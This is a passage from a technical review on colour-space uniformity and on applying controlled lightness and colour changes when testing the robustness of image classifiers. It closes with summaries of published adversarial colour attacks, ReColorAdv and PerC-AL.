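| CIELAB | 0.370 | 1.29 | 0.410 | 1.33 |
| Jzazbz | 0.375 | 1.30 | 0.456 | 1.37 |

CIELAB has the lowest error with CIEDE2000, and CIELUV has the lowest with the banding model. Azimi and colleagues expected the first result, because CIEDE2000 starts from CIELAB's coordinates and reweights them. The banding model is based on measurements of contrast sensitivity, not on CIELAB, and the three perceptual spaces have similar errors with it.

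The ranking of the spaces also depends on how the thresholds are summarised. Azimi and colleagues also computed separate STRESS scores for local and global uniformity from the banding model's thresholds. Jzazbz was the most uniform SDR space on both, although it had the highest error of the three perceptual spaces in the table. These scores are therefore not a good basis for choosing between the three.

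The gap between linear and gamma-encoded RGB is much larger. With the banding model, gamma-encoding linear RGB lowers its error by 0.41, and switching from gamma-encoded RGB to CIELUV lowers it by only another 0.10. This agrees with the earlier finding that encoded greys are a fair substitute for lightness. But the scores average over every direction of colour change, so they do not measure how uniform L* or Jz is on its own.

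For HDR colours up to 10,000 cd/m², ICtCp did better than Jzazbz on both measures, with scores of 0.518 against 0.662 using CIEDE2000 and 0.853 against 0.935 using the banding model. This contradicts the 2017 comparison. Azimi and colleagues point out that the earlier uniformity test left out changes in luminance, used ellipses for only 150 colours, and included no colours brighter than 100 cd/m².

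Another possible reason is that ICtCp keeps the standard PQ curve, which Dolby fitted to contrast thresholds, while Jzazbz adjusts that curve to better match judgments of lightness. A measure based on thresholds is likely to favour the standard curve.

Neither result is conclusive. CIEDE2000 is not designed for HDR luminances, and the error score was checked against observers for only one pair of encodings. Jzazbz scored slightly better than ICtCp in the measurements by Basova and colleagues, which include larger differences, but the gap was within the margin of error.

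### Hue linearity

A test that fades colours depends on hue linearity, the straightness of a space's lines of constant hue.

Zhao and Luo (2020), in *Hue linearity of color spaces*, ran two experiments on an HDR display with a wide gamut. Observers matched the hues of different colours in one, and in the other picked out the red, yellow, green and blue that had no trace of a neighbouring hue. Zhao and Luo then computed how much the hue angle varied among colours of the same perceived hue, for their own data and for three older data sets. They also tested IPT, a 1998 space designed to have straight hue lines.

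| Standard deviation of hue angle | CIELAB | CAM16-UCS | IPT | Jzazbz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four data sets combined, 565 colours | 3.8° | 4.3° | 2.9° | 2.9° |
| Blues in those sets | 6.7° | 6.5° | 3.0° | 3.0° |
| New hue-matching data | 5.4° | 5.1° | 4.8° | 4.9° |
| New pure-hue data | 2.0° | 1.8° | 1.8° | 2.3° |

Jzazbz's advantage is mostly in the blues, where its error is less than half of CIELAB's. On the new pure-hue data, it did slightly worse than the other three spaces. CAM16-UCS is the best space for small differences but no better than CIELAB overall, so a space with a good STRESS score can still have curved hue lines.

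This test did not include CIELUV. CIELUV assigns the same hue to a coloured light and its mixtures with white, but people see the hue change as white is added, which is known as the Abney effect. Blue, for example, looks more purple. Jzazbz is therefore the better choice for fading the colour of a blue sky or a blue car.

### From small differences to large ones

The rankings change with the size of the colour differences. The first row of the next table repeats scores for COMBVD. The other rows come from two undated data sheets on a Technical University of Berlin server, *Performance (STRESS values) for large colour difference data (LCD)* and *Performance fSTRESS for Extra Large Colour Difference data (ELCD)*.

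| Size of differences in CIELAB units | Pairs | STRESS of CIELAB | STRESS of CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under about 5 | 3,813 | 42.9 | 29.2 |
| 14 on average | 128 | 24.5 | 22.7 |
| 41 on average | 98 | 33 to 35 | 40 to 41 |

CIEDE2000 has a clear lead for small colour differences, almost no lead for large ones, and does worse than CIELAB for very large ones. Huertas, Rivas and Melgosa, in *Assessing Large Color Differences Using 3 Step Color Series*, also found that CIELAB predicted large differences best, but with a STRESS of 53.5. Their observers' judgments differed from one another by 43.6 units, so people also find large differences harder to judge consistently. For such reasons, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive test of colour‐difference formulae and uniform colour spaces*, separated large from small differences when they tested 17 formulas on 28 data sets.

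Large differences also look smaller than the sum of the small steps between the same two colours. *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* cites strong evidence for these diminishing returns from a crowdsourced experiment, in which people judged each of 320 sets of three colours 250 to 300 times. Straight-line distance in a colour space cannot reproduce this effect, because the steps along a straight line always add up to its full length.

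A common remedy is to raise the distance to a power below 1. For CAM16-UCS, Basova and colleagues used

ΔE_new = 1.41 ΔE^0.63

With the correction, doubling the distance increases the predicted difference by only 55 per cent. The correction lowered the STRESS of CAM16-UCS on their own data from 62.5 to 52.8, but it raised the share of errors above 2 JNDs from 19 to 34 per cent on vivid or bright colours in all their data combined.

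A power law cannot correct every error, because it never changes which of two differences is larger. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports that sensitivity to just-noticeable differences and sensitivity to larger ones followed roughly opposite trends across half of the hue circle. People may therefore detect small changes easily at a hue where large changes look modest.

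### What this means for perturbing photographs

Perturbations in robustness tests are usually large. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption raises the L* of a dark grey by 11 units at severity 1 and by 51 at severity 5. Basova and colleagues used pairs of greys 3 and 12 units apart as references and counted these differences as 3 and 12 JNDs. On that scale, the corruption ranges from about 11 to 51 JNDs.

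For greys, the evidence is better than one would expect from the STRESS scores. L* is based on Munsell samples whose neighbouring steps are about 10 units apart, the size of a moderate perturbation, so a tester can reasonably assume that a 10-unit change looks similar on a dark grey and on a light grey. It is harder to defend the claim that a 40-unit change looks four times as large as a 10-unit change. If the exponent of 0.63 applied to L*, it would look only 2.4 times as large.

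Comparisons between strong colours and greys are less reliable. Suppose a classifier tolerates a change of 20 CIELUV units on red cars and 25 on grey ones. These tolerances differ by a factor of 1.25, which is smaller than CIELUV's average error of 1.31 to 1.43 times even for just-noticeable differences. Azimi and colleagues also found larger errors towards the edge of the gamut, where vivid reds lie. The result would therefore not be evidence that the classifier is more sensitive to visible changes in red cars.

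Almost all of these experiments used uniform patches, so their results may not hold as well for photographs. Rousselot and colleagues note that people see colour differences differently in textured images. Fine texture can hide a change that would be obvious on a plain surface. When they compared image-quality measures with viewers' ratings of distorted HDR photographs, the measures predicted the effect of colour distortions poorly, even when computed in Jzazbz or ICtCp.

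The average ΔE over a photograph therefore specifies a perturbation precisely but is only a rough guide to how large it looks. If a study depends on the visible size, the tester can measure it by adapting the grey-pair method. Observers see one photograph before and after a fixed change, and adjust the change to a second photograph until both changes look equally large.

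## Changing an image's lightness by a set amount

A program can change the L* or Jz of every pixel by an exact amount, but the saved file usually contains a slightly different change. sRGB cannot store every colour the calculation produces, and it stores the rest as whole numbers. The procedure therefore ends with a measurement:

1. Decode the code values to linear light.
2. Convert linear light to XYZ. For Jzazbz, multiply by the assumed luminance of white.
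3. Convert XYZ to the chosen colour space.
4. Change the lightness coordinate and keep a stated pair of colour coordinates fixed.
5. Convert back to linear red, green and blue.
6. Apply a gamut rule to every pixel with a channel below 0 or above 1.
7. Encode the channels, multiply by 255 and round.
8. Decode the rounded image and compute how far each pixel actually moved.

Step 1 assumes an sRGB file. Some photographs have a colour profile for a wider gamut, and a loader that ignores the profile will compute the wrong XYZ values. The CSS Working Group's rule is that browsers should convert an image with a valid profile from the profile's colour space and treat an image without one as sRGB. The same rule works here.

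Libraries provide most of these conversions, but their conventions differ. Colour Developers' *Source code for colour.models.cie_luv* takes XYZ with white at Y = 1, returns L* on a scale of 0 to 100 and uses D65 by default. It has a pair of functions for u′, v′ and L* coordinates, so a tester can change L* at constant chromaticity without computing u* and v*. A related function converts u′ and v′ to CIELUV and sets L* to 100 if the caller omits it. Kornia, a library for PyTorch, takes RGB values between 0 and 1, so a program must divide code values by 255 first.

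### Rounding

For greys, a change of one code shifts L* by between 0.27 and 0.51 units. Rounding can therefore put a grey about a quarter of a unit off target. This error hardly matters for a step of 10 but makes a step of 0.5 unreliable.

The program should keep decimals until step 7 and compute every severity level from the original image. If it makes level 2 by darkening the saved file of level 1, rounding errors accumulate. Pixels that differed in the original but became black at level 1 also stay identical if a later step lightens the image.

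### Resizing, compression and normalisation

Most models resize an image before they process it, and resizing averages neighbouring pixels. For example, a fine mesh of black and white pixels shrinks to a uniform grey of code 128, with an L* of 53.6. Lowering L* by 20 after resizing gives 33.6. If the program lowers L* before resizing, the white pixels drop to an L* of 80 but the black ones cannot get any darker. The average then has an L* of 42, so the model receives a step of less than 12 units. Altering the image at the size the model uses avoids this. *LCMem* (2025), a paper on detecting memorised images, states that it resizes to 512 × 512 pixels, scales the values to between 0 and 1, and then applies the perturbation.

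Saving the changed image as a JPEG adds a second perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that models did worse on the published JPEG files of ImageNet-C than on the same corruptions computed in memory. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore lists most corruptions twice, once computed in memory and once from the published files. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) warns that even at the maximum JPEG quality of 100, encoding can affect the image and the model's performance.

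The ImageNet-C project strongly prefers that testers use its stored JPEGs rather than recompute the corruptions, according to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms. This makes sense for a shared benchmark because everyone then tests on the same pixels. Saving a new test's images in a lossless format such as PNG gives the same advantage without JPEG compression. If the system under test normally receives JPEGs, the tester should compress both the altered and unaltered images at the same quality, so that the comparison isolates the lightness change.

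Normalisation is the last step. Many models subtract a fixed mean from each channel and divide by a fixed standard deviation. This is harmless after the perturbation, but its outputs are not code values, so the sRGB formulas cannot be applied to them. Some preprocessing instead subtracts each image's own mean. Unless pixels have clipped, this cancels a constant shift in code values, so a model could pass the test without receiving a changed input. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026), which adds a constant to every pixel of small greyscale pictures of clothing, used a classifier with no normalisation layer.

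### Five ways to alter lightness

Lowering the lightness by 20 is only one of several possible changes. The table compares four that act on a whole image. The shift, the scaling and the curve each lower a middle grey from an L* of 50 to 30, and the contrast change assumes an image with a mean L* of 50.

| Alteration | L* 0 | L* 20 | L* 50 | L* 80 | L* 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: L* − 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
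| Scale: 0.6 L* | 0 | 12 | 30 | 48 | 60 |
| Curve: 100 (L*/100)^1.737 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 68 | 100 |
| Contrast: 50 + 0.6 (L* − 50) | 20 | 32 | 50 | 68 | 80 |

A constant shift is the natural choice when a given severity should produce the same change in lightness in every pixel. It also preserves differences in lightness, except at the ends of the scale. Subtracting 20 from L* turns every grey at or below 20 black, which removes shadow detail from a night scene but not from a snow scene.

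Scaling L* down changes light areas most and reduces contrast throughout, but it does not turn different greys black. Multiplying u* and v* by the same factor as L* keeps chromaticity fixed.

Like a gamma adjustment, the curve leaves black and white unchanged, but it alters contrast unevenly. Around an L* of 20, differences between neighbouring greys shrink to about half, while near white they grow by about 70 per cent. If a model fails on the resulting image, the cause may be the reduced contrast in the shadows rather than the lower average lightness.

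Clark and colleagues matched each photograph's lightness distribution to a dark or light target, which effectively gave each photograph its own curve. This controls how light the finished image is but not the size of the change, since a photograph that was already dark changes little when matched to the dark target. Their method is better suited to studying what models learn from dark and light images than to measuring how much darkening a model can tolerate.

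A contrast change multiplies the difference between each pixel's L* and the image's mean L* by a fixed factor. Only a factor above 1 can move a grey outside the L* range of 0 to 100. Changing L* while keeping u* and v* fixed also avoids the colour cast that ImageNet-C's contrast formula produces.

To change only part of a picture, the program multiplies the shift by a mask M, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside:

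L*new = L* + ΔL* × M

A mask with a hard edge adds an outline to the image, with a lightness step of 20 units in this example, and the model could respond to that outline. Letting M fall gradually from 1 to 0 over several pixels weakens the outline. A useful control is to apply the same mask to an unimportant part of the image, so that both versions contain an edge with the same length and lightness step.

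### Lowering the orange pixel by 20 units

The orange pixel (200, 100, 50) has an L* of 53.6. The next table shows the effect of lowering its lightness by 20 units in CIELUV and CIELAB, a fifth of the black-to-white scale, and by the same fraction in Jzazbz. White at 100 cd/m² has a Jz of 0.167, so the Jz step is 0.0334, and the orange's Jz falls from 0.0919 to 0.0584. The last column gives the total distance moved in each space divided by the lightness step.

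| Lowered | Kept fixed | Linear red, green, blue | Code values | Distance / step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L* | u*, v* | 0.274, 0.030, −0.022 | none | 1.00 |
| L* | u′, v′ | 0.209, 0.046, 0.012 | (126, 61, 28) | 1.95 |
| L* | a*, b* | 0.261, 0.032, 0.000 | (140, 50, 0) | 1.00 |
| Jz | az, bz | 0.265, 0.030, −0.007 | none | 1.00 |
| Jz | u′, v′ | 0.219, 0.048, 0.012 | (129, 62, 29) | 1.20 |

With u* and v* fixed, the new chromaticity is u′ = 0.381 and v′ = 0.560. Converting back gives XYZ = (0.120, 0.078, −0.012), which no real light could produce. With u′ and v′ fixed, the calculation reduces to multiplying linear light by

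k = ((33.6 + 16) / (53.6 + 16))³ = 0.362

All three channels stay between 0 and 1. After rounding, the pixel has an L* of 33.7, so the achieved step is 19.9 units.

The CIELAB result lies almost exactly on the edge of the sRGB gamut, with a blue value of −0.00003, which rounds to 0. The Jz step with az and bz fixed leaves the gamut, but a wide-gamut display might still show the colour because its Z is slightly positive. The colour's L* is 33.4, so L* and Jz agree closely on the size of the step.

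Lowering Jz while keeping chromaticity fixed requires a search, because no short formula gives the multiplier k. The program tries a value of k, computes Jz and adjusts k until Jz reaches 0.0584, which here happens at k = 0.379. The total distance (ΔE) is then 1.20 times the lightness step, compared with 1.95 times in CIELUV, because Jzazbz gives less weight to the loss of chroma. A tester who holds chromaticity fixed and reports only ΔE would therefore describe nearly the same picture as a large colour change in CIELUV and a modest one in Jzazbz.

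Lightening the orange by 20 units takes it out of the gamut whether the program keeps u* and v* fixed or u′ and v′ fixed. Linear red reaches 1.04 in the first case and 1.23 in the second. If the program clips the second result, the pixel gains 16.7 units of L* instead of 20.

### Colours outside the gamut

Clipping is fast and gives the same result before or after the sRGB encoding, because the encoding curve leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Chroma reduction keeps L* and hue fixed and moves the colour towards grey until it fits in the sRGB gamut. Programs usually find the stopping point by binary search on chroma. The table shows the result of each method for the orange after its step of 20 units with u* and v* fixed.

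| Remedy | Code values | L* | Chroma | Hue angle | ΔE*uv from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 33.6 | 89.5 | 26.5° | 20.0 |
| Clipping | about (143, 49, 0) | 34.0 | 80.1 | 20.9° | 23.3 |
| Reducing chroma | (132, 57, 0) | 33.6 | 67.2 | 26.5° | 29.9 |

Clipping produces a colour closer to the intended one, but it shifts the hue almost 6 degrees towards red and makes the pixel slightly too light. Reducing the chroma changes the lightness by exactly the set amount and keeps the hue, but it removes a quarter of the chroma.

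The damage from clipping depends on how far outside the gamut a colour lies. The CSS Working Group considers clipping acceptable for colours not far outside, especially when a channel is dark or negative, as in this example. It gives a bright blue with linear RGB values of 0.5, 1 and 3 as a counterexample. Clipping reduces the blue channel to 1, the same value as green, and changes the hue angle in Oklab by 69 degrees. W3C's *Disagreements over gamut mapping* describes significant shifts in hue and lightness when a program clips a plane of Oklab colours that all had the same lightness.

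Chroma reduction can leave very light yellows and cyans nearly grey, because the line of constant lightness can run just outside the gamut for a long way before entering it. W3C's *Better than Lab?* shows this with the yellow of a wide-gamut display, which comes out with very little chroma in sRGB. The remedy is to compare the current colour with its clipped version at each step of the search, and to accept the clipped version as soon as the two differ by less than 2 in CIEDE2000. The CSS draft treats that value as one just-noticeable difference, and uses 0.02 as the equivalent in Oklab.

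When a colour falls outside the gamut in a lightness test, it is better to change its chroma than its lightness. In a discussion of the CSS rules, Burzo reported weights of 1 for lightness, 2.6 for chroma and 1.3 for hue from Ján Morovič's book on gamut mapping, and read them as showing that people tolerate changes in chroma best and changes in lightness worst. *Towards Color-Faithful Low-Light Image Enhancement via Adaptive Color Debiasing and Saturation Rectification* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its method brightens dark photographs and converts any out-of-gamut chroma into a change of lightness. This may well produce a better-looking photograph, but in a robustness test it would alter the quantity the tester is trying to control.

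All these rules treat each pixel separately, and the CSS draft cautions that its algorithms are meant for individual colours. In a photograph of a red flower, the pixels within the petals may differ mainly in chroma. Reducing each pixel's chroma to the edge of the gamut makes them nearly alike, so the petals lose their texture. For photographs, the draft recommends a method that preserves the relations between neighbouring pixels but may also change colours inside the gamut. That makes it unsuitable for a test in which every pixel should change by a known amount. An alternative is to reduce the chroma of the original image first, by one factor for all pixels, until both it and the darkened version fit the gamut. The test then compares two slightly faded photographs without gamut errors.

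Rejecting images is the cleanest remedy for individual images, but it carries the greatest risk of biasing the collection. Dropping every photograph with more than 1 per cent of its pixels out of gamut, for example, leaves a greyer collection with fewer flowers, toys and traffic signs. The tester should also reject the same photographs at every level. Otherwise level 5 contains an easier or harder set of pictures than level 1, and a change in accuracy could come from the selection rather than the change in lightness.

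Darkening an image with u′ and v′ fixed keeps its colours in gamut. A test needs a rule for handling out-of-gamut colours when it lightens vivid images or requires u* and v* to stay fixed.

### Building severity levels

Evenly spaced factors or parameters rarely give evenly spaced steps in lightness. *LCMem* multiplies brightness by 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2 at its four levels. Applied to code values, these factors raise the L* of grey 60 by 3, 8, 15 and 25 units, and grey 200 becomes white at the second level.

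The tester can choose the levels directly in L*. A reasonable method is to find the largest change at which people still recognise the content and few pixels clip, then divide it into equal steps. If that limit is 30 units, five levels would be 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. Darkening and lightening need separate limits. A level of 0, where the image goes through the whole procedure with no change in lightness, is also worth including.

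Clipping makes the achieved change smaller than the nominal one. If a quarter of an image is already black, lowering L* by 20 changes the average by only 15. The tester can keep the shift at 20 and report both numbers, or search for a larger shift that brings the average change to 20. In this image, the larger shift would be 26.7, and every pixel that was not already black would change by more than the stated 20. Keeping the shift at 20 is better if the test concerns how large the change in the object looks, provided the object itself does not clip.

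Fixed levels also leave gaps. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, instead choose the parameter at random for each image and sort the results by the change they measure afterwards. Their measure of change is

Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF)

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. Shen and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption covered 59 per cent of the range, while their own test images covered all of it. They then fitted a smooth, non-increasing curve of accuracy against Δv and used the area under it as the score. Uneven bin counts therefore affect the score's precision more than its value.

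The same design works with the achieved change in L* in place of Δv, and this is arguably the better measure for lightness. VIF compares local variation within two images, so adding a constant to every pixel leaves VIF at 1 until pixels begin to clip. A photograph could therefore become obviously darker with a Δv of 0. Studies of lightness benefit from reporting both Shen and colleagues' scale, which measures how much detail a perturbation destroys, and the change in L*, which measures how much the lightness shifts, because a drop in accuracy at a Δv near 0 cannot be attributed to lost detail.

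### Matching lightness to hue and chroma

To compare a model's sensitivity to lightness with its sensitivity to colour, a tester needs changes that are equally large by some measure. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies this principle to spatial frequencies, which correspond to fine and coarse patterns. It disturbs different frequencies in an image but keeps the root-mean-square difference from the original constant, so that differences in accuracy reflect the frequency and not the amount of distortion. For lightness, hue and chroma, the colour difference ΔE can serve as the common measure.

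In CIELUV, a change in chroma at constant L* and hue has a ΔE equal to its size, just as a lightness step does with u* and v* fixed. To match a given ΔE with a turn in hue, the angle has to be

Δh = 2 arcsin(ΔE / (2C*))

The orange has a chroma of 89.5, so a ΔE of 10 requires rotating its hue by 6.4 degrees. The table shows three changes of that size and the equivalent of each in CIELAB.

| Change in the orange | Code values | ΔE*uv | ΔE*ab |
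|---|---|---|---|
| L* raised by 10 | (229, 126, 83) | 10 | 11.1 |
| Hue turned 6.4° towards red | (204, 96, 70) | 10 | 11.6 |
| Chroma lowered by 10 | (194, 103, 63) | 10 | 7.9 |

The hue and chroma changes are equal in size in CIELUV, but in CIELAB the hue change is almost 50% larger. A finding that the model tolerates chroma changes better than hue changes could therefore come entirely from the choice of space. The tester should repeat the test with changes matched in a second space, and trust the finding only if it holds in both.

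If chromaticity is fixed instead, the lightness step must be smaller, because a step of 5.1 units of L* already moves the orange by a ΔE*uv of 10.

Greys are harder to match. Rotating a pixel's hue moves it by at most twice its chroma, so a pixel with a chroma of 4 cannot reach a ΔE of 10, and a true grey does not move at all. The average ΔE over the whole image can be matched by searching for the right hue angle, but the hue change then falls almost entirely on the vivid areas, while the lightness change covers everything. If the image shows a brown dog against a white wall, the dog changes more in the hue condition than in the lightness condition. Matching only within a mask of sufficiently coloured pixels, and applying all three changes through that mask, gives a fairer comparison.

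### Checks before running the model

The first check is that the procedure returns every code value in the level-0 images exactly as it was, since their lightness is not changed. A difference usually means that the program used one matrix or white point to convert into the colour space and another to convert back. The CSS draft fixes the chromaticity of D65 at x = 0.3127 and y = 0.3290 to keep small discrepancies from accumulating over repeated conversions. The tester should also check the L* or Jz that the program gives for white, because a mistake made in both directions cancels and leaves the code values unchanged.

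The tester should check the distribution of achieved ΔL* and ΔE across the pixels of each altered image, not only the mean. A constant shift of −20 should produce a narrow peak in ΔL* at −20. A second group of pixels near 0 indicates shadows that were already black, and a long tail in ΔE at constant ΔL* indicates vivid colours that lost chroma. The mean, the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles for every image make outliers easy to find.

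The program must count out-of-gamut pixels before it applies the gamut rule, because afterwards every pixel is in gamut. The count is most informative when reported for each image and level, with separate figures for pixels that became too dark, too light or too saturated. An average of 2 per cent over a collection could mean that 2 per cent of the pixels in every image are out of gamut, or that every pixel is out of gamut in one image out of fifty. If the object's outline is available, the share within the object matters more than the share in the background.

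Finally, people should still be able to recognise the content, since an error on an image that nobody can recognise is hardly the model's fault. To check this, Shen and colleagues showed participants each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise, and asked them to choose one of 16 categories. No participant saw the same original twice, in any version, because seeing a clear version would make a darkened one easier to recognise. After qualification tests and checks for careless answers, 7,718 people remained, with about 70,000 answers on altered images and 50,000 on unaltered ones.

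A single lightness test needs far fewer people. Five per image, the number Shen and colleagues used, would be enough to find a level at which recognition starts to fall. Exposure time affects the result, because someone with ten seconds to view a dark photograph will recognise more than someone with a fifth of a second. The display also affects the result, especially for dark images, so the tester should keep the screen and room lighting the same throughout.

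### Which space to choose

L* is enough for changing only the lightness of ordinary sRGB images, and the choice between CIELUV and CIELAB affects only the colour coordinates. CIELUV is more convenient for tests that imitate illumination because it includes u′ and v′. CIELAB is better for tests that darken an image while keeping its colour coordinates fixed, at least for colours like the orange, which ends up at the edge of the gamut in CIELAB but outside it in CIELUV. CIELAB also allows direct comparison with work that reports CIEDE2000.

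Jzazbz is the better choice for HDR images with known luminances, and for matched changes in chroma, particularly in blue areas.

### What to report

Another group can repeat a test only if it knows every choice that affects the pixels. A complete description of a darkening test could look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Encoding and white point | sRGB, D65 |
| Assumed luminance of white | None for L*; 100 cd/m² for Jz |
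| Alteration | L* lowered by 6, 12, 18, 24 or 30 in every pixel, stopping at 0 |
| Kept fixed | u′ and v′ |
| Gamut rule | None needed; chroma reduction at constant L* and hue if lightening |
| Order of steps | Resize to 512 × 512, alter, round to 8 bits, save as PNG, normalise |
| Achieved change | Mean and 5th to 95th percentile of ΔL* and ΔE*uv at each level |
| Losses | Share of clipped pixels, number of rejected images |
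| Software | Library, version and any settings left at their defaults |

The version number matters because definitions change. Since April 2025, the CSS draft has corrected a discrepancy in its CIEDE2000 sample code, changed the transfer function of one of its wide-gamut spaces, and begun to allow three gamut-mapping algorithms instead of one. Two programs that both follow "the CSS method" can therefore produce different pixels.

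A uniform change in lightness involves no chance, but many tests set the severity or the position of a mask at random and so need to store the random seed for each image. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), a comparison of 44 models, documents its images, data splits and scoring in detail, but its authors did not keep the seeds for the individual synthetic corruptions, so others can generate corruptions of the same kind but not the same images. *SwordBench* handles chance by running its tests on two kinds of noise with five seeds each. Storing seeds and testing with several of them are both less important if the altered files are published, and a few thousand images at model resolution take little storage.

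## What robustness tests have found

Published tests of lightness and colour fall into two kinds. In a fixed test, the tester applies the same change to every image and reports the model's average accuracy. In a worst-case test, usually called an adversarial attack, a program searches separately for a change to each image that makes the model err, normally within a set limit. If the model is right on only 3 per cent of images after this search, harmful changes exist for nearly all the images, but those changes may be rare in ordinary photographs.

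Perceptual colour spaces appear mostly in worst-case tests, because attackers want changes that people will not notice. Fixed tests still rely on code values, gamma and HSV.

### One colour mapping for the whole image

The main attack built on CIELUV is ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and Feizi introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Most earlier attacks changed each pixel separately, and only slightly, because large independent changes look like noise. ReColorAdv applies a single function to the colour of every pixel, so if one shade of blue turns slightly purple, it does so wherever it occurs. This preserves edges and shading, so the change can be larger before anyone notices it.

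The program stores f as a grid of colours, with 16 levels of L* and 32 each of u* and v*. Every grid point has an adjustable output colour, and the program interpolates between grid points. Laidlaw and Feizi kept the L* grid coarse because a finer grid sometimes mapped different shades of the same object to unrelated colours. Such a grid might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

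Two restrictions limit the change. No colour may move by more than a set amount along each axis, and similar colours should move in similar ways. The second restriction is a penalty that compares the shift at each grid point g_j with the shift at each of its neighbours g_k:

L_smooth = Σ_j Σ_k ‖(f(g_j) − g_j) − (f(g_k) − g_k)‖

The program then looks for the f that minimises

L_adv + 0.05 L_smooth

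where L_adv falls as a wrong label gains on the correct one. It takes 300 steps, each guided by the gradient of this sum, and keeps the best result.

Laidlaw and Feizi tested the attack on a ResNet-32 classifier using CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. They ran it in both CIELUV and RGB, and compared it with an attack that changes each pixel separately by up to 8 codes. They also tested classifiers with extra training on attacked images. TRADES is a training method that balances accuracy against resistance to small changes in each pixel. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier labelled correctly.

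| Classifier | No attack | ReColorAdv in RGB | ReColorAdv in CIELUV | Separate pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| No defence, greyscale input | 88.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained on ReColorAdv in CIELUV | 88.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 | 5.7 |
| Trained on separate pixel changes | 84.8 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 30.6 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 81.3 | 59.2 | 53.6 |

The two colour spaces give similar results on the undefended classifier, but the classifier trained with TRADES loses 3 points to the RGB version of the recolouring and 25 to the CIELUV version. Training against small changes in RGB therefore protected the classifier much better from recolouring limited in RGB than from recolouring limited in CIELUV.

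Converting the images to grey removes most of the attack's changes to u* and v*, but accuracy still falls to 4.1 per cent (greyscale row). Small changes in lightness that vary by colour seem to be enough to defeat this classifier.

Laidlaw and Feizi concluded that CIELUV makes the attack stronger and less visible. The evidence that it is stronger depends on whether the RGB and CIELUV bounds were equally loose. In RGB, each channel could change by about 25 codes. In CIELUV, L* (0 to 100) and u* and v* (−100 to 100) were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each could change by up to 0.06. That allows 6 units of L* and 12 of u* and v*, but the paper gives 3 instead of 12. For a mid-grey, a single RGB channel could move by about 30 codes if the limit was 12, making the CIELUV bound looser than the RGB one, or by about 20 if it was 3, making it tighter. The rescaling also leaves out some vivid colours,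 such as pure sRGB red, which has a u* of 175.

In an appendix test with a shorter search, the undefended classifier kept 8.2 per cent accuracy against the RGB version of the attack, 4.4 per cent against CIELUV, 2.6 per cent against YPbPr (a video encoding) and 2.1 per cent against a modified HSV. Neither of the last two spaces is perceptually uniform, so uniformity cannot be what makes the attack strong. Accuracy rose from 4.4 to 8.4 per cent when each CIELUV axis had its own separate curve, so much of the attack's strength comes from being able to treat each colour differently.

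The evidence that the CIELUV changes are less visible than the RGB ones is a set of example pictures. In one, the RGB version leaves bright green patches. Laidlaw and Feizi used LPIPS, a distortion measure that compares a neural network's responses to two images and correlates with human judgments, to study combinations of attacks but not to compare CIELUV with RGB. The strongest combination added separate pixel changes and small spatial shifts to ReColorAdv, and cut the TRADES classifier's accuracy to 5.7 per cent.

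### Attacks that minimise colour difference

ReColorAdv fixes a bound and looks for the most harmful change inside it. An attacker can also look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's widely used attack, C&W, does this with distance in RGB. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, replaced that distance with CIEDE2000, summed over the image as

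C₂ = √(Σ ΔE₀₀²)

They illustrated the motive with a patch of strong green, on which random noise of up to 15 codes is visible when added to the green channel but not when added to the blue channel.

The first version, PerC-C&W, puts C₂ into the C&W formula and needs a slow search for the right balance between colour difference and misclassification. The faster version, PerC-AL, alternates between the two goals, stepping towards misclassification while the predicted label is still correct and reducing C₂ once it is wrong. It rounds to whole-number pixel values after every step, so the final image can be stored in an ordinary image file.

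The researchers attacked Inception v3, an image classifier, using 1,000 photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. Each attack had to make the classifier assign a particular wrong label, and every method succeeded on every image. DDN is a faster attack that also minimises RGB distance. The last column shows the root-mean-square colour difference per pixel, which is C₂ divided by 299, the square root of the number of pixels.

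| Attack | Distance minimised | RGB distance | Largest change in codes | C₂ | Per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | RGB | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 | 0.38 |
| DDN | RGB | 0.82 | 7.6 | 112 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | CIEDE2000 | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | CIEDE2000 | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL roughly halves the colour difference while making larger changes in RGB. The ranking of attacks by size therefore reverses when size is measured by colour difference instead of RGB change, even though the photographs, classifier and success rate are the same.

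The practical gain is smaller than it appears in the table. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that CIEDE2000 differences below 1 are imperceptible, those from 1 to 2 are visible only on close examination, and those from 2 to 10 are visible at a glance. All four attacks average well below 1 per pixel, although individual pixels can exceed it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may be slight for changes this small. The benefit grows when the attacker wants the classifier to be confidently wrong. At their highest confidence setting, when any wrong label will do, the average difference per pixel is about 0.8 for C&W and 0.4 for PerC-AL.

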